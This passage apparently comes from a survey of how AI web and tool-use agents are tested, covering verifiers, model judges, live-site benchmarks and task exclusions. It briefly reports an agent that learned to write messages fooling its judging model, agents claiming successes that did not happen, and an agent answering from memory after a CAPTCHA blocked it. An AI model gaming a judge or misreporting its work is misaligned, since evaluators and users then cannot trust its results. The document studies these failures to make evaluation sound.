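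| Check the final state | The data after the run with the data after a correct run | Harmful extra changes pass, or harmless ones fail |
| Check every write action | The agent's changes with a list of expected changes | A good solution fails because nobody foresaw it |
| Recompute the answer | The agent's answer with one fetched at test time | The answer changes between the two readings |
| Ask a model to judge | The record of the run with the user's request | The judge accepts false claims of success, or finds faults that aren't there |

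### Checking the final state

Checking the final state lets the agent take any route it likes, because only the result counts. The tester still has to decide what to do about changes that nobody asked for. Let *R* be the set of changes that a correct run makes and *A* the set that the agent made. There are two simple rules:

- **Extras permitted:** the run passes if *A* contains everything in *R*.
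- **Extras forbidden:** the run passes only if *A* = *R*.

In Δτ-Bench, the benchmark with six successive tool collections, Qiao and colleagues count a run as a success if it makes all the required database changes, even if it also makes others. As an invented example, suppose a user has hotel bookings for Friday and Saturday and asks the agent to cancel Friday's. A run that cancels both would still count as a success.

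| What the agent changes | Extras permitted | Extras forbidden | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels Friday | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Cancels Friday and Saturday | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Cancels Friday and saves an unsent draft email | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Cancels Saturday | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The agent that cancels both bookings leaves the user without a room on Saturday but would still pass under Δτ-Bench's rule. The extra call would slightly lower its efficiency score, but the success rate wouldn't reflect the mistake.

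Forbidding all extra changes has the opposite problem, as the draft email shows. A better rule lists the required changes and the harmless ones, and fails a run that makes any other change. The tester can find the harmless changes by having several people complete the task in different ways and noting what else changes in the database.

Even with a good rule for extra changes, checking only the final state misses what the agent did along the way. If the agent puts a meeting in the wrong slot and then moves it, the final calendar is correct. Froger and colleagues give a similar example as a reason for checking each write action instead. How much the temporary mistake matters depends on the task. It is harmless if the meeting was private, but if the calendar sent invitations, the invitees may have received the wrong time.

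### ARE's verifier, step by step

ARE's verifier, which looks only at write actions, compares the ones the agent took with the smallest set that completes the task.

Suppose the user writes: "Reply to Ana's email and accept lunch on Friday. Two minutes later, ask Ben in Chats if he wants to come. Then tell me you're done." The scenario's writer would expect three actions:

| Expected action | Must match exactly | May vary in wording | Comes after |
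|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to Ana | Which email it answers | The acceptance | The user's request |
| Message Ben | Which chat it goes to | The question about lunch | The reply to Ana, by 120 seconds |
| Report to the user | Nothing | The statement that it's done | The message to Ben |

The agent searches the inbox, replies to Ana at 10:00:30, messages Ben at 10:02:41 and reports to the user at 10:02:50. The verifier then does the following:

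1. **Count the tools.** The agent used the email reply, the chat message and the message to the user once each, as expected. If any count differed, the run would fail here, before the verifier had looked at a single message.
2. **Sort the expected actions.** Each one goes after those it depends on, which gives the order in the table.
3. **Check the exact arguments.** For the reply to Ana, the verifier looks for an agent action that used the same tool and that it hasn't already matched. The ID of the email must be identical.
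4. **Check the flexible arguments.** A language model reads the user's request and both versions of the text, and decides whether they are equivalent. It has guidelines for each tool, such as how to treat the signature of an email.
5. **Check the order.** The message to Ben counts only if the verifier has already matched the reply to Ana with an earlier action.
6. **Check the timing.** The agent wrote to Ben 131 seconds after replying to Ana, which is within the tolerance for a delay of 120 seconds.
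7. **Check completeness.** The run passes once every expected action has a match.

The order matters only when one action depends on another. If the user had also asked for a calendar entry, the agent could have added it before or after writing to Ben, as long as it did so before reporting back.

Small changes to the run would make it fail at different steps:

| What the agent does instead | Step at which it fails |
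|---|---|
| Adds the lunch to the calendar without being asked | Count |
| Sends Ben a second message to correct a typo | Count |
| Answers an older email from Ana | Exact arguments |
| Tells Ben that lunch is on Saturday | Flexible arguments |
| Writes to Ben first and then to Ana | Order |
| Writes to Ben after four minutes | Timing |

The calendar entry and the corrected typo show how strict the count is, since many users would be happy with both. The verifier also rejects equivalent actions, such as using Messages instead of Chats, so Froger and colleagues have the scenario writers state the user's preferences in the request. This is why the example says "in Chats". Scenario writers can only do this for alternatives they have thought of.

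### How often ARE's verifier is right

To test the verifier, Froger and colleagues hand-labelled 450 agent runs on Gaia2 with the correct verdicts. They compared the verifier with a language model working alone, which judged each run from one prompt containing all the agent's actions and all the criteria. Precision is the share of passed runs that deserved to pass, and recall is the share of deserving runs that passed.

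| Judge | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE's verifier with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| ARE's verifier with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| ARE's verifier with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B judging alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

When the model judged alone, almost half of the runs it passed should have failed. The figures imply that about a third of the 450 runs should have passed. ARE's verifier would have given a success rate close to that, while the model alone would have given about 50%.

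Llama 3.3 did both the flexible checks in the verifier and the judging in the comparison, so the improvement comes from dividing the work. A program checks the counts, IDs, order and times, and the model only has to compare short texts. But Llama 3.3 is an old model, and a stronger one might do much better alone.

The labels also limit what the 0.98 means. People recorded the outcome they expected from the verifier under its rule that only the foreseen actions count. A run that used Messages instead of Chats could therefore count as a correct rejection, even if the user would have been satisfied. The study shows that the verifier applies its rules accurately, but it doesn't measure how often those rules reject a good run.

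Froger and colleagues also ran a test that takes less work and that any tester can copy. They altered the expected actions in ways they knew would either keep the solution correct or make it wrong, then checked that the verdict changed accordingly. This test catches only the errors that somebody has anticipated. The team found an unanticipated one when they used an early version of the verifier to train an agent, which learned to write messages that fooled the judging model. Adding a check on style stopped this.

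### Good runs that strict checks reject

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures how often benchmarks fail runs that should pass. It examines 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed all 150, and people reviewed 104, including every run on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | What its checks examine | Failures reviewed | Good runs rejected | Broken tasks |
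|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop work) | Final state of the computer and its apps | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, page address and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena (office software) | Records and fields in the database | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | Answer compared with a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 |

Overall, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, with a margin of error from about 10% to 22%. In one WebArena task, the agent was marked as failing even though it correctly listed five book recommendations. One OSWorld task was about the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. AssistantBench's answers rarely change, but its agents search the live web, and some ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work.

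If a tenth of an agent's failures are really successes, an agent that scores 20% should have scored about 28%, and one that scores 60% should have scored 64%. This correction can only raise scores, because the audit didn't check whether any of the passing runs should have failed.

Strict checks can also change a ranking. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces figures from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 runs that experts graded. The experts found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed 55.1% of its WebArena tasks, GPT-4o 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. WebArena's own rules gave them 30.8%, 25.6% and 29.5%, which moved Qwen2.5-VL from third to second.

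WorkArena's results in the audit suggest that checking database fields works well when a task has one correct record, although 24 runs are too few to rule out occasional errors. *OpenComputer* (2026) also supports reading the data directly. On 120 completed runs, a program that inspected each application's state agreed with people on 113, and a model judge with the same checklist agreed on 95. The model judge did worst when agents worked in a command-line terminal, where it could see only part of the output.

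### Working out the answer at test time

A replica's database can't supply the answer to a question such as "What does the flight cost?", because the price is stored on a server that someone else runs. The tester has to look up the price at the same time as the agent.

Yin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCP-101*, do this with a second agent. Their benchmark has 101 tasks that use live tools. One asks for a file listing the five most recently opened issues in a large software project, a list that may be out of date within hours. Each task goes through three stages:

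1. **Planning.** Before the test, a model drafts a plan with the exact tool calls and the code for extracting the answer. People then correct it and check it in at least three runs. This took about 120 hours of expert work.
2. **Parallel runs.** The agent under test receives only the user's request. At the same time, a reference agent follows the plan and produces the current answer.
3. **Comparison.** A model compares the two outputs and gives a score from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counts as success.

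The agent doesn't have to follow the plan, but its answer has to match the plan's result, so a correct agent can fail if the plan contains a mistake. One task asks for the first five YouTube results for "AI-generated art tools", but the plan printed in the paper uses the query "AI art generator tutorial". An agent that did what the user asked would probably find different videos.

*MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses programs instead of a reference agent. Of its 84 checking programs, 48 fetch the current answer, such as a flight price, the weather or the number of open issues. Another 32 compare the agent's output with a fixed answer, and four check its format. GPT-5 passed 66% of the checks with current answers and 62% of those with fixed ones, so changing answers were no harder for it to find. Some models had separate trouble with format. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed only 51%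 of the format checks, which shows that a program can reject an answer for its format as well as its content.

Luo and colleagues object to model judges for this kind of task because a model's knowledge stops at its training date, and because judges favor certain styles and invent facts. The first objection is strong when the judge sees only the agent's answer, but it hardly applies to LiveMCP-101, whose judge also sees a fresh reference answer. A reference agent needs a good plan for every task, and MCP-Universe needs a program for every kind of answer, so neither method saves much work.

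### When the answer changes between two readings

Both methods assume that the agent and the tester see the same facts, but they rarely look at exactly the same moment. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on a certain day. There are two (the prices are invented):

| | 10:02, when the agents look | 10:08, when the tester looks |
|---|---|---|
| Flight A | $212 | $219 |
| Flight B | $215 | $215 |

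Two agents are asked to find the cheapest flight. One correctly answers "Flight A, $212". The other overlooks Flight A and answers "Flight B, $215". By the time the tester looks, Flight B is the cheapest, so checking the agents' choices against current prices would mark the second agent's choice correct.

| Rule | "Flight A, $212" | "Flight B, $215" |
|---|---|---|
| Flight and price must match the tester's reading | Fail | Pass |
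| Price must be within 5% of the tester's reading | Pass | Pass |
| Answer must match the results saved during the agent's run | Pass | Fail |

Requiring an exact match fails the correct agent and passes the careless one, while allowing a tolerance passes both. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) has its model judge accept numbers within 5% of the reference, which is sensible for a rounded population figure but too loose for choosing between two similar fares.

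The last rule works because it uses what the agent could see at the time. But if the agent never opened the page that lists Flight A, the saved results won't contain the flight, and the careless answer will look right. The tester can catch this by separately recording all the flights just before the run and again just after. If both records give the same answer, the tester can score the run normally. If they differ, somebody has to look at the times in the trajectory.

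Shortening the gap between readings also helps. If the correct answer changes once an hour on average, at random moments, the chance that it changes within six minutes is about 10% (1 − e^−0.1), and within 30 seconds it is less than 1%. Running a reference agent in parallel, as Yin and colleagues do, keeps the gap short only if both agents reach the important page at about the same time. A reference agent that follows a plan may get there in seconds, while the agent under test is still comparing tools.

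Some tasks can be scored without the correct value. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) scores the effects of the agent's tool calls, not its reply, so changing data matters less. It takes the required effects from a run that succeeded. But some tasks fail because a file or table they refer to no longer exists when the test is run, and *DynamicMCPBench* doesn't measure how many equally good calls its checks miss.

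### Key nodes and the first model judges

On live websites, a tester can't read the database or write a program for every page. In 2024, *WebCanvas* proposed checking for key nodes, which are actions or states that every correct run should pass through, such as a certain page address or a selected filter. Its 542 tasks contain 2,439 key nodes, about 4.5 per task. The agent can take any steps between them, and changes elsewhere on the page don't affect the score.

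Key nodes can still go out of date when a site changes its URLs or functions. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, the older collection that WebCanvas refined, and found that 47% were no longer possible or had outdated reference solutions.

They therefore built a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and a model judge called WebJudge. The judge works in three steps:

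1. From the task alone, a model lists the key points that a successful run must satisfy, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot from the run, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. A model reads the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

Earlier judges used either the last screenshot alone or all the screenshots at once. Their agreement with people fell on long runs, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high even at 80 steps. The table shows each judge's average percent agreement with people across the agents it could be applied to.

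| Judge | With GPT-4o | With o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (all screenshots and the final reply) | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| Autonomous Evaluation (last screenshot) | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| WebJudge | 83.6 | 85.7 |

A version with a small model trained to select screenshots reached 87.0%.

These percentages make the judges look better than they are, because most runs failed. Human graders found that the six agents completed 39% of the tasks on average, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with them 61% of the time. WebVoyager's judge had reached 85.3% agreement on its own benchmark, which shows that agreement measured on one set of tasks doesn't carry over to another.

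Agreement of 85.7% is enough to separate agents whose scores are far apart, but it is less useful for agents with closer scores. People gave OpenAI's Operator 61.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's computer-use agent 56.3%, a difference of five points. WebJudge, using o4-mini, gave them 58.3% and 47.3%, a difference of 11 points.

WebJudge also ignores the agent's final reply, because agents often claim things that didn't happen, which misleads the judge. This is reasonable when the task is to reach a certain page. But when the user has asked a question, the reply is the result, and a judge that ignores it can't detect a wrong answer.

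### How well newer judges agree with people

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) focuses on false positives, which are failed runs that a judge passes. In its tests, WebVoyager's judge passed at least 45% of failed runs and WebJudge passed at least 22%. The paper's own judge, the Universal Verifier, passed between 1% and 8%, and it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The researchers attribute the improvement to the Universal Verifier's design, but it used GPT-5.2 while the other two judges are listed with GPT-4o and o4-mini, so the newer model may explain part of it.

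Several of its design choices suit tasks whose correct outcome changes. The judge writes its criteria before it sees the run, so that it can't fit them to what the agent did. Some criteria are conditional. For example, if the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, the judge checks the screenshots for what was in stock and drops the criterion that doesn't apply. It also gives two scores, one for how well the agent worked and one for whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall can earn full marks for its work and still fail on the outcome. A separate step looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping cart, which would pass under Δτ-Bench's rule.

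False positives flatter weak agents most, because weak agents have more failed runs. Let *s* be the true success rate, *f* the share of failed runs that the judge passes and *m* the share of successful runs that it fails. The reported rate is

*s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*.

With *f* = 22% and an assumed *m* of 10%, an agent that really completes 30% of its tasks would score 42%, and one that completes 60% would score 63%. The gap between them would shrink from 30 points to about 20.

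Judges can also be too strict. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 100 runs. The strictest judge passed only 2 of the 56 runs that the majority had failed. The benchmark uses it for that reason, even though its strictness makes the published scores too low.

*PROBE* (2026) describes a judge that was too strict to be useful. It had to decide whether agents had broken policies that require some interpretation. Two people disagreed on only one of 208 cases, so the question had a clear answer. In the other 207, the judge found violations 77% of the time, compared with 20% for the people. It agreed with them in only 40% of those cases, while a judge that never found a violation would have agreed in 80%.

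Giving the judge something specific to compare seems to help. In LiveMCP-101, the judge compares two outputs, and Yin and colleagues report a weighted kappa above 0.85 between the judge and experts (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Kappa was above 0.78 when the judge assessed whole trajectories. They sampled only 30 tasks, but covered six models. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) similarly gives its judge a checked list of key points for each task.

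These results range from 40% agreement to nearly the level of people, so a tester can't assume that a judge that did well on another benchmark will do well on their own tasks. It is safer to have two people label about a hundred runs from those tasks, with enough successes and failures to estimate *f* and *m* separately, and to publish both estimates with the score.

### When the page changes before the judging

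Judges often score a run hours or days after it ends. Suppose an agent reports at 2 pm that a jacket is in stock for $80, but the jacket has sold out by the time a judge opens the shop's page at 6 pm. The agent's answer looks made up to the judge, even though it was correct when the agent gave it.

Judges that visit websites are the most exposed to pages changing after a run. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such judges as agents that fetch the sources an answer cites and check its claims against them. They can catch errors that aren't visible in the agent's final output, but they cost more to run. If a page has changed since the run, the judge tests whether a claim is true now, not whether it was true when the agent made it.

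WebJudge avoids the problem by working from screenshots saved during the run. But a screenshot shows only the visible part of the page. If the delivery charge was further down, the judge can't tell whether the agent missed it. Dong and colleagues couldn't reach a verdict on 5 of their 150 runs, even though all of them had screenshots.

A tester on live sites should therefore save, at every step, the screenshot, the page's text and code, any tool results and the time. A judge that visits websites should open these saved copies first and use the live page only for facts that don't change. For a question about the cheapest or newest item, the tester also needs a copy of the full list from the time of the run, since the agent's record may leave out an item the agent overlooked.

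Saved evidence also lets other people regrade the runs with a better judge. Princeton's leaderboard for *Online Mind2Web* has downloadable records, though it lists only models from 2025 and no longer adds new ones.

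## Running tests on live websites

Testers can't stop a live website from changing during a test, but they can settle the wording of the tasks, the location and the rules for failures in advance. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the WebVoyager benchmark, shows what can go wrong when they don't. The team had two people check every task and compared how other teams had run the benchmark. They found 11 shortcomings, five in the tasks and six in how people ran and scored them, and then built a revised version with 535 tasks.

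### Tasks that name the site

In WebVoyager, the agent starts on a particular site, but most tasks don't say it has to stay there. An agent that can't find a vegetarian lasagne on Allrecipes can search Google instead, which is a different and often easier task. The revised tasks name the site, and an agent that finishes on another site fails.

Agents leave the site if they can. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in the WebRetriever Challenge, a competition on live websites. An early version could open any web address. In a run of 70 tasks, it queried data services directly in 18 and visited search engines in 21. Such shortcuts produced 58% of its correct answers. Han then removed the agent's ability to open any address it chose.

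A test of whether an assistant finds the right answer can allow any website, since someone who just wants a recipe won't mind where it comes from. Specifying a site makes more sense when the test measures how well the assistant operates websites, or when an employer restricts the assistant to approved ones.

The verb in a task's instructions also matters. One WebVoyager task is to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, although the tester only wants the agent to find one. Akkil and colleagues changed the verb to "find". They kept the phrase "highly-rated", which people can interpret differently, but also wrote success criteria for each task. Their graders agreed on 95.9% of the verdicts.

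About 15% of the original tasks, such as finding the men's 100 metres world record, hardly needed browsing. The team replaced these with harder ones, such as finding the earnings target in Adobe's press release for the last quarter of 2023. An agent has to do more work to find this target, but it is still an old fact that a newer model may remember.

### Dates that move with the calendar

More than 75 of WebVoyager's tasks contain fixed dates, and many of those dates have passed. An agent can't find a hotel room in Bali for January 2024, however capable it is. The revised benchmark replaces each date with a short piece of code:

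`[@eval:(now() + timedelta(days=20)).strftime('%B %d %Y')]`

The script sets the check-in date 20 days after the current date and the check-out date 24 days after it. A tester who runs it on 30 April 2025 gets a stay from 20 to 24 May 2025, and one who runs it a year later gets a stay equally far ahead. Keeping this interval the same matters because a distant date may require many clicks through a calendar. Difficulty can still vary a little, since 20 days ahead is sometimes in the current month and sometimes in the next.

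Other teams edited the dates by hand. The developers of the agent Agent-E added eight months to each date, which works only until the new dates pass. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates in 64 tasks forward by three years and kept the day and month.

Both methods can change the day of the week, and so can adding a fixed number of days. Saturday, 2 December 2023 becomes a Wednesday in 2026, when hotel prices and flight times may be different. WebVoyager's Louvre task already has mismatched days, because it asks for "the weekend of March 3-5, 2024" and 3 March 2024 was a Sunday. A better template would pick, for example, the first Friday at least 20 days ahead.

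Tasks can also depend on the time of day. One task in the original benchmark is to find locksmiths in Texas City that are "open now", so the right answer changes between morning and evening. The revised task is to find locksmiths open at 10 am. Because templates produce new wording for every test, the tester should save the final text of each task with the results.

### The tester's location

The same address can show different pages in different countries. According to Akkil and colleagues, the sports site ESPN shows or hides ice hockey on its front page depending on where the visitor is. Amazon changes its language by location, and sites in the EU often open with a cookie notice that the agent has to deal with first. An agent tested in Germany may therefore need more steps than the same agent tested in the United States.

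Few teams report where they ran their tests. The audit compares eleven earlier WebVoyager results, and only three include a location, two in India and one in the United States. Akkil and colleagues recommend running every agent from the same country, and suggest the United States for their own benchmark. Someone choosing an assistant for an office in Madrid should run the test from Madrid, even though the score will be harder to compare with published ones.

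Location can also determine whether a site opens. Han couldn't reach 16 of the 100 sites in the competition's public tasks from the network used for development. Some may have worked elsewhere.

### Blocks, outages and retries

A site can stop an agent with a CAPTCHA, limit how many requests it accepts, or be down. WebVoyager tried to leave out sites with CAPTCHAs, but Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary now sometimes show them. Only three of the eleven earlier results in the audit came with a rule for such cases, which was to count them as failures.

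The tester should write down the rule before the first run, including which runs may be repeated, because afterwards they will know which rule gives their agent a better score. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) tested a small web agent from Microsoft and allowed more repeats than the WebRetriever Challenge did.

| Test | What the tester may repeat | What the tester may not repeat |
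|---|---|---|
| Emergence WebVoyager | Runs that failed because of a CAPTCHA, a request limit or an outage | Runs that failed because of the agent's decisions or bugs in its software |
| Fara-7B | Runs that a browser or connection error cut short, up to five times | Runs that the agent ended itself, or that used up their 100 steps |
| WebRetriever Challenge | A single step, such as a failed call to the model | A task that has started |

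Allowing many retries makes the web look more reliable than it is. Suppose a site drops 40% of sessions at random. With five retries, an agent would get a working session on 99.6% of tasks (1 − 0.4⁶), while a user who tries once would get one on 60%. Retries are fine for comparing two models, as long as the tester also reports how many each model needed.

A retry on a live site doesn't start from the same state as the first attempt. Awadallah and colleagues open a new browser session for each retry, but that doesn't undo what the agent has already done on the site, such as submitting a form. Tasks with write actions should therefore get no automatic retries.

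Evaluators also need a rule for scoring unfinished tasks. In Han's first entry in the competition, the agent finished only 79 of 100 tasks before time ran out. It scored 31% on all 100 tasks, but 39% on the ones it finished. Awadallah and colleagues count unfinished tasks as wrong, which is safer because otherwise an agent could raise its score by being slow on difficult tasks.

### Whether a block counts as the agent's failure

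One reason to count blocks as failures is that users will run into them too. Xu and colleagues dropped 31 of the 139 popular sites they considered for their benchmark CAP because the sites blocked automated access or required a login. An assistant that can't use a fifth of popular sites is less useful than its score on the rest suggests.

The main reason not to count blocks as failures is that they can depend on the tester's set-up as much as on the agent. Pham-Dinh and colleagues dropped all 43 of WebVoyager's Cambridge Dictionary tasks because, in two full runs, 93% of attempts on that site ended with the agent reporting a bot check, compared with at most 2.4% on any other site. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) included the same 43 tasks in their scores for *RMSWeb*, a study of how to train small web agents. If blocks counted as failures, an agent could lose almost seven points in one lab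 and none in the other.

Counting blocks as failures also rewards developers whose agents get past bot checks. Akkil and colleagues consider it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect this of an agent. If a task needs a site that shows a CAPTCHA, they let a person complete it, and the agent then carries on. This method suits a product such as OpenAI's Operator, which hands logins and CAPTCHAs to the user, according to the company's *Computer-Using Agent*. But it overstates what an assistant could do unattended, such as overnight.

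When comparing models, it is better to leave out blocked sites, provided the tester drops the whole site for every agent. If the tester drops only the blocked runs, each agent ends up with a different set of tasks. For the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed a site if at least half of the runs on it ended at a bot check or similar barrier, not counting CAPTCHAs at a login. This removed nine sites with 20 tasks. On the remaining sites, only 5 of 560 runs ended at such a barrier.

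Someone deciding whether to buy an assistant should test it from the network where people will use it and count runs blocked by a website as failures. Evaluators can easily publish scores with and without the blocked runs, along with how many runs were blocked.

When a website blocks an agent, the tester has to look at what the agent did next. An early version of Han's agent ran into a CAPTCHA and answered from memory. Such a run shouldn't count as a success even if the answer is right. A good agent would report that it couldn't reach the page.

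### Checking that tasks are still possible

A person should try every task shortly before the test, from the same location as the agents. Xu and colleagues left about a week between preparing each task and testing agents on it. Awadallah and colleagues had people check all 609 tasks in their benchmark, WebTailBench, and designed the tasks to stay valid until at least the end of November 2025. They may refresh the tasks after that date, because restaurants close, shops discontinue products, and employers fill vacancies.

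The person checking also has to distinguish impossible tasks from difficult ones, because removing difficult tasks or making them easier raises the score without improving the agent. The developers of Browser Use, an open-source web agent, removed 55 WebVoyager tasks as "impossible", but Akkil and colleagues found that many were only difficult. The developers of another agent, Skyvern, made some tasks easier. For example, they changed a task that asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with five stars to accept 4.5.

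A sensible rule is to remove a task only if two people fail at it and can say what is missing from the site. The tester should publish the list of removed tasks with reasons. Akkil and colleagues also want earlier scores recalculated without the removed tasks, which is possible only if the earlier testers published results for each task.

The three teams below all started from WebVoyager's 643 tasks.

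| | Fara-7B | RMSWeb | Back to Basics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed as impossible or outdated | 48 | 55 | 64 |
| Removed because the site blocked the agent | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| **Tasks left** | **595** | **588** | **536** |
| Expired dates | About 50 tasks moved to future dates | Moved to future dates | 64 tasks moved by three years |

Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed the 48 tasks that Awadallah and colleagues had removed, the 43 Cambridge Dictionary tasks, and another 16 that they had run with outdated wording. They found those 16 by comparing task texts, and they write that no removal depended on whether an agent had solved the task. This matters because if testers look for broken tasks only among an agent's failures, removing those tasks can only raise the agent's score.

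Liu and colleagues removed tasks they considered outdated if new dates couldn't fix them. They describe their set of 588 tasks as based on Browser Use, which kept the same number. If the two lists are the same, RMSWeb's scores leave out some tasks that were difficult rather than outdated.

### How exclusions move a score

If a tester removes a share *r* of the tasks, the score on the full set is

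*S*(all) = (1 − *r*) × *S*(kept) + *r* × *S*(removed).

The effect therefore depends on how many tasks the tester removes and how much the agent's results on them differ from its results on the rest. Pham-Dinh and colleagues ran one of their agents on the full benchmarks and calculated its scores with and without the removed tasks.

| | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks removed | 107 of 643 | 20 of 300 |
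| Success on the removed tasks | 16% | 20% |
| Success on all tasks | 60.3% | 25.7% |
| Success on the kept tasks | 69.2% | 26.1% |

Removing 107 tasks raised the agent's WebVoyager score by almost nine points because it had passed only 17 of them. On Online-Mind2Web, the agent did nearly as well on the removed tasks as on the others, so removing them hardly changed its score.

On Fara-7B's list of 595 tasks, the same agent would have scored between 62% and 65%, depending on how many of its 17 successes the list included. The choice of list alone can therefore make one agent look better than another. Fara-7B scored 73.5% on 595 tasks, and the main agent in *Back to Basics* scored 65.5% on 536. The gap doesn't measure how much better Fara-7B is, because the lists, test dates and limits all differed.

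Han sorted the 100 public competition tasks by the best result the agent had achieved on each across all its runs:

- It answered about 55 correctly.
- In 13, the reference answer was outdated or used a different definition.
- In 16, the site was unreachable.
- Most of the rest failed because of the agent's mistakes, missing abilities or obstacles such as image CAPTCHAs.

The agent solved 55% of all tasks. If the tasks with unreachable sites and those with bad reference answers don't overlap, it solved about 77% of the 71 tasks with a working site and a valid answer (55/71). Han notes that some tasks belong to more than one group. If all 13 tasks with a bad reference answer were also on unreachable sites, 84 tasks would remain and the score would be about 65%. These scores are higher than any single run would give, because they count a task as solved if any version of the agent solved it.

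The 77% is closer to what the agent can do when everything works, and the 55% is closer to what a user on that network would have got. Readers can work out one figure from the other only if the tester also publishes the size of each group and any overlap between them.

### Time-stamped evidence for each answer

Han's 13 bad reference answers had two causes. On some sites, the data had changed since the benchmark's makers recorded the answer. In other cases, the makers had used a different definition from the agent's. For example, they recorded a gas's warming effect over 100 years, while the agent gave the figure for 20 years. Without a record of the original page, a later tester can't easily tell these cases apart, or tell either from a plain mistake.

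Han therefore suggests storing a dated screenshot with every reference answer. The tester should also note the page's address, the location, and any filters or definitions that affect the number. CAP lists when each task was prepared and provides archived pages where available.

This record is separate from the screenshots of the agent's own run. If the two disagree, the tester can compare the dates and look at the site again. Suppose the reference lists 412 open issues for a library, and the agent reports 409 three days later. If the agent's screenshot shows 409, the answer was right and the reference was out of date. If it shows 412, the agent misread the page.

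If an answer changes often, the person checking it should check it again on the day of the test. Liu and colleagues ran all their models in the same period so that changes to the sites would affect each model about equally.

### Why Operator scored 87% and then 68.6%

In January 2025, OpenAI reported that the model behind Operator, its web agent, completed 87% of WebVoyager's tasks. Akkil and colleagues later tested Operator on their revised version of the benchmark and measured a success rate of 68.6%. The rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site, and runs took between 29 seconds and almost 23 minutes.

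It would be easy to read the 18-point difference as a failure to reproduce OpenAI's result, but the two tests differed in several ways:

- **Tasks.** The revised benchmark dropped easy tasks and added harder ones. OpenAI had also removed some tasks, and the audit couldn't establish which.
- **Rules.** An agent that found the answer on the wrong site now failed.
- **Product.** OpenAI later replaced Operator's original model with a newer one based on o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator Agent gets o3 upgrade for more precise browser control*. Akkil and colleagues don't say which version they tested.
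- **Sites.** The websites had changed between the two tests.

A rough calculation suggests that harder tasks can't explain the whole difference. If Operator passed all of the easy tasks, which made up 15% of the original set, its success rate on the others was about 85% (72/85). If it had then failed all of the harder tasks, which make up about a tenth of the revised set, and kept its 85% success rate on the rest, it would have scored about 76%. The stricter rules, the changed sites, the grading or the product itself would have to account for the remaining seven or eight points.

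Awadallah and colleagues tested computer-use-preview, the version of OpenAI's model that developers can use, on their 595 WebVoyager tasks and got 70.9%. Those tasks were mostly the original ones with new dates, so harder tasks aren't needed to explain a score of around 70%. But this wasn't the same product either. In OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025), the company says it ran WebVoyager in Operator's own browser because the model relies on visible controls such as the search bar and the back button. Awadallah and colleagues used different software.

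Together, these results are good evidence that other testers shouldn't expect to get 87%, but they don't show that OpenAI measured it wrongly. To measure how much of the difference comes from poor reproducibility, someone would have to run the same version of Operator on OpenAI's task list under OpenAI's rules, though the sites would still have changed since its test.

### Duties to the sites

A form that an agent submits during a test can reach a real person. WebTailBench includes tasks such as reserving a table in Tallahassee and mentioning a peanut allergy, applying for a police job in Alaska, and buying a replacement key. If ten agents each completed the reservation task three times, the restaurant would receive 30 fake reservations.

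Awadallah and colleagues train their agent to stop at "critical points" unless the user has given permission to go on. These are the moments before the agent would do one of the following:

- use personal information, such as a name or card number, to complete a transaction
- send a message or an application on somebody's behalf
- do something that is hard to reverse, such as buying a ticket

If the agent stops before making the reservation, the tester can see whether it found the right table and filled in the right time, but can't test the last step. Whether an agent stops there depends on its training, and another agent may go ahead. The tester should add a safeguard outside the agent, by withholding payment details and blocking the final request before it leaves the browser, as ClawBench does. Withholding payment details isn't enough, because many restaurants ask only for a name and a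 phone number.

A test that needs the final step is best run on a replica or a test account that the site's owner has agreed to provide. Xu and colleagues list purchases with real money and other strong side effects among the limits of what CAP covers. Leaving out such steps creates a gap in what live benchmarks measure, but this is reasonable because it avoids harming the sites.

Reading pages also puts a load on a site when many agents do it at once. On Online-Mind2Web, Pham-Dinh and colleagues allowed only one run at a time on each site and waited two minutes before starting the next. They had seen more bot checks as requests increased, so heavy testing can distort the results as well as burden the site. The waits add little time on a benchmark with about two tasks per site. On WebVoyager, with about 43 tasks per site, they would add almost an hour and a half for each agent.

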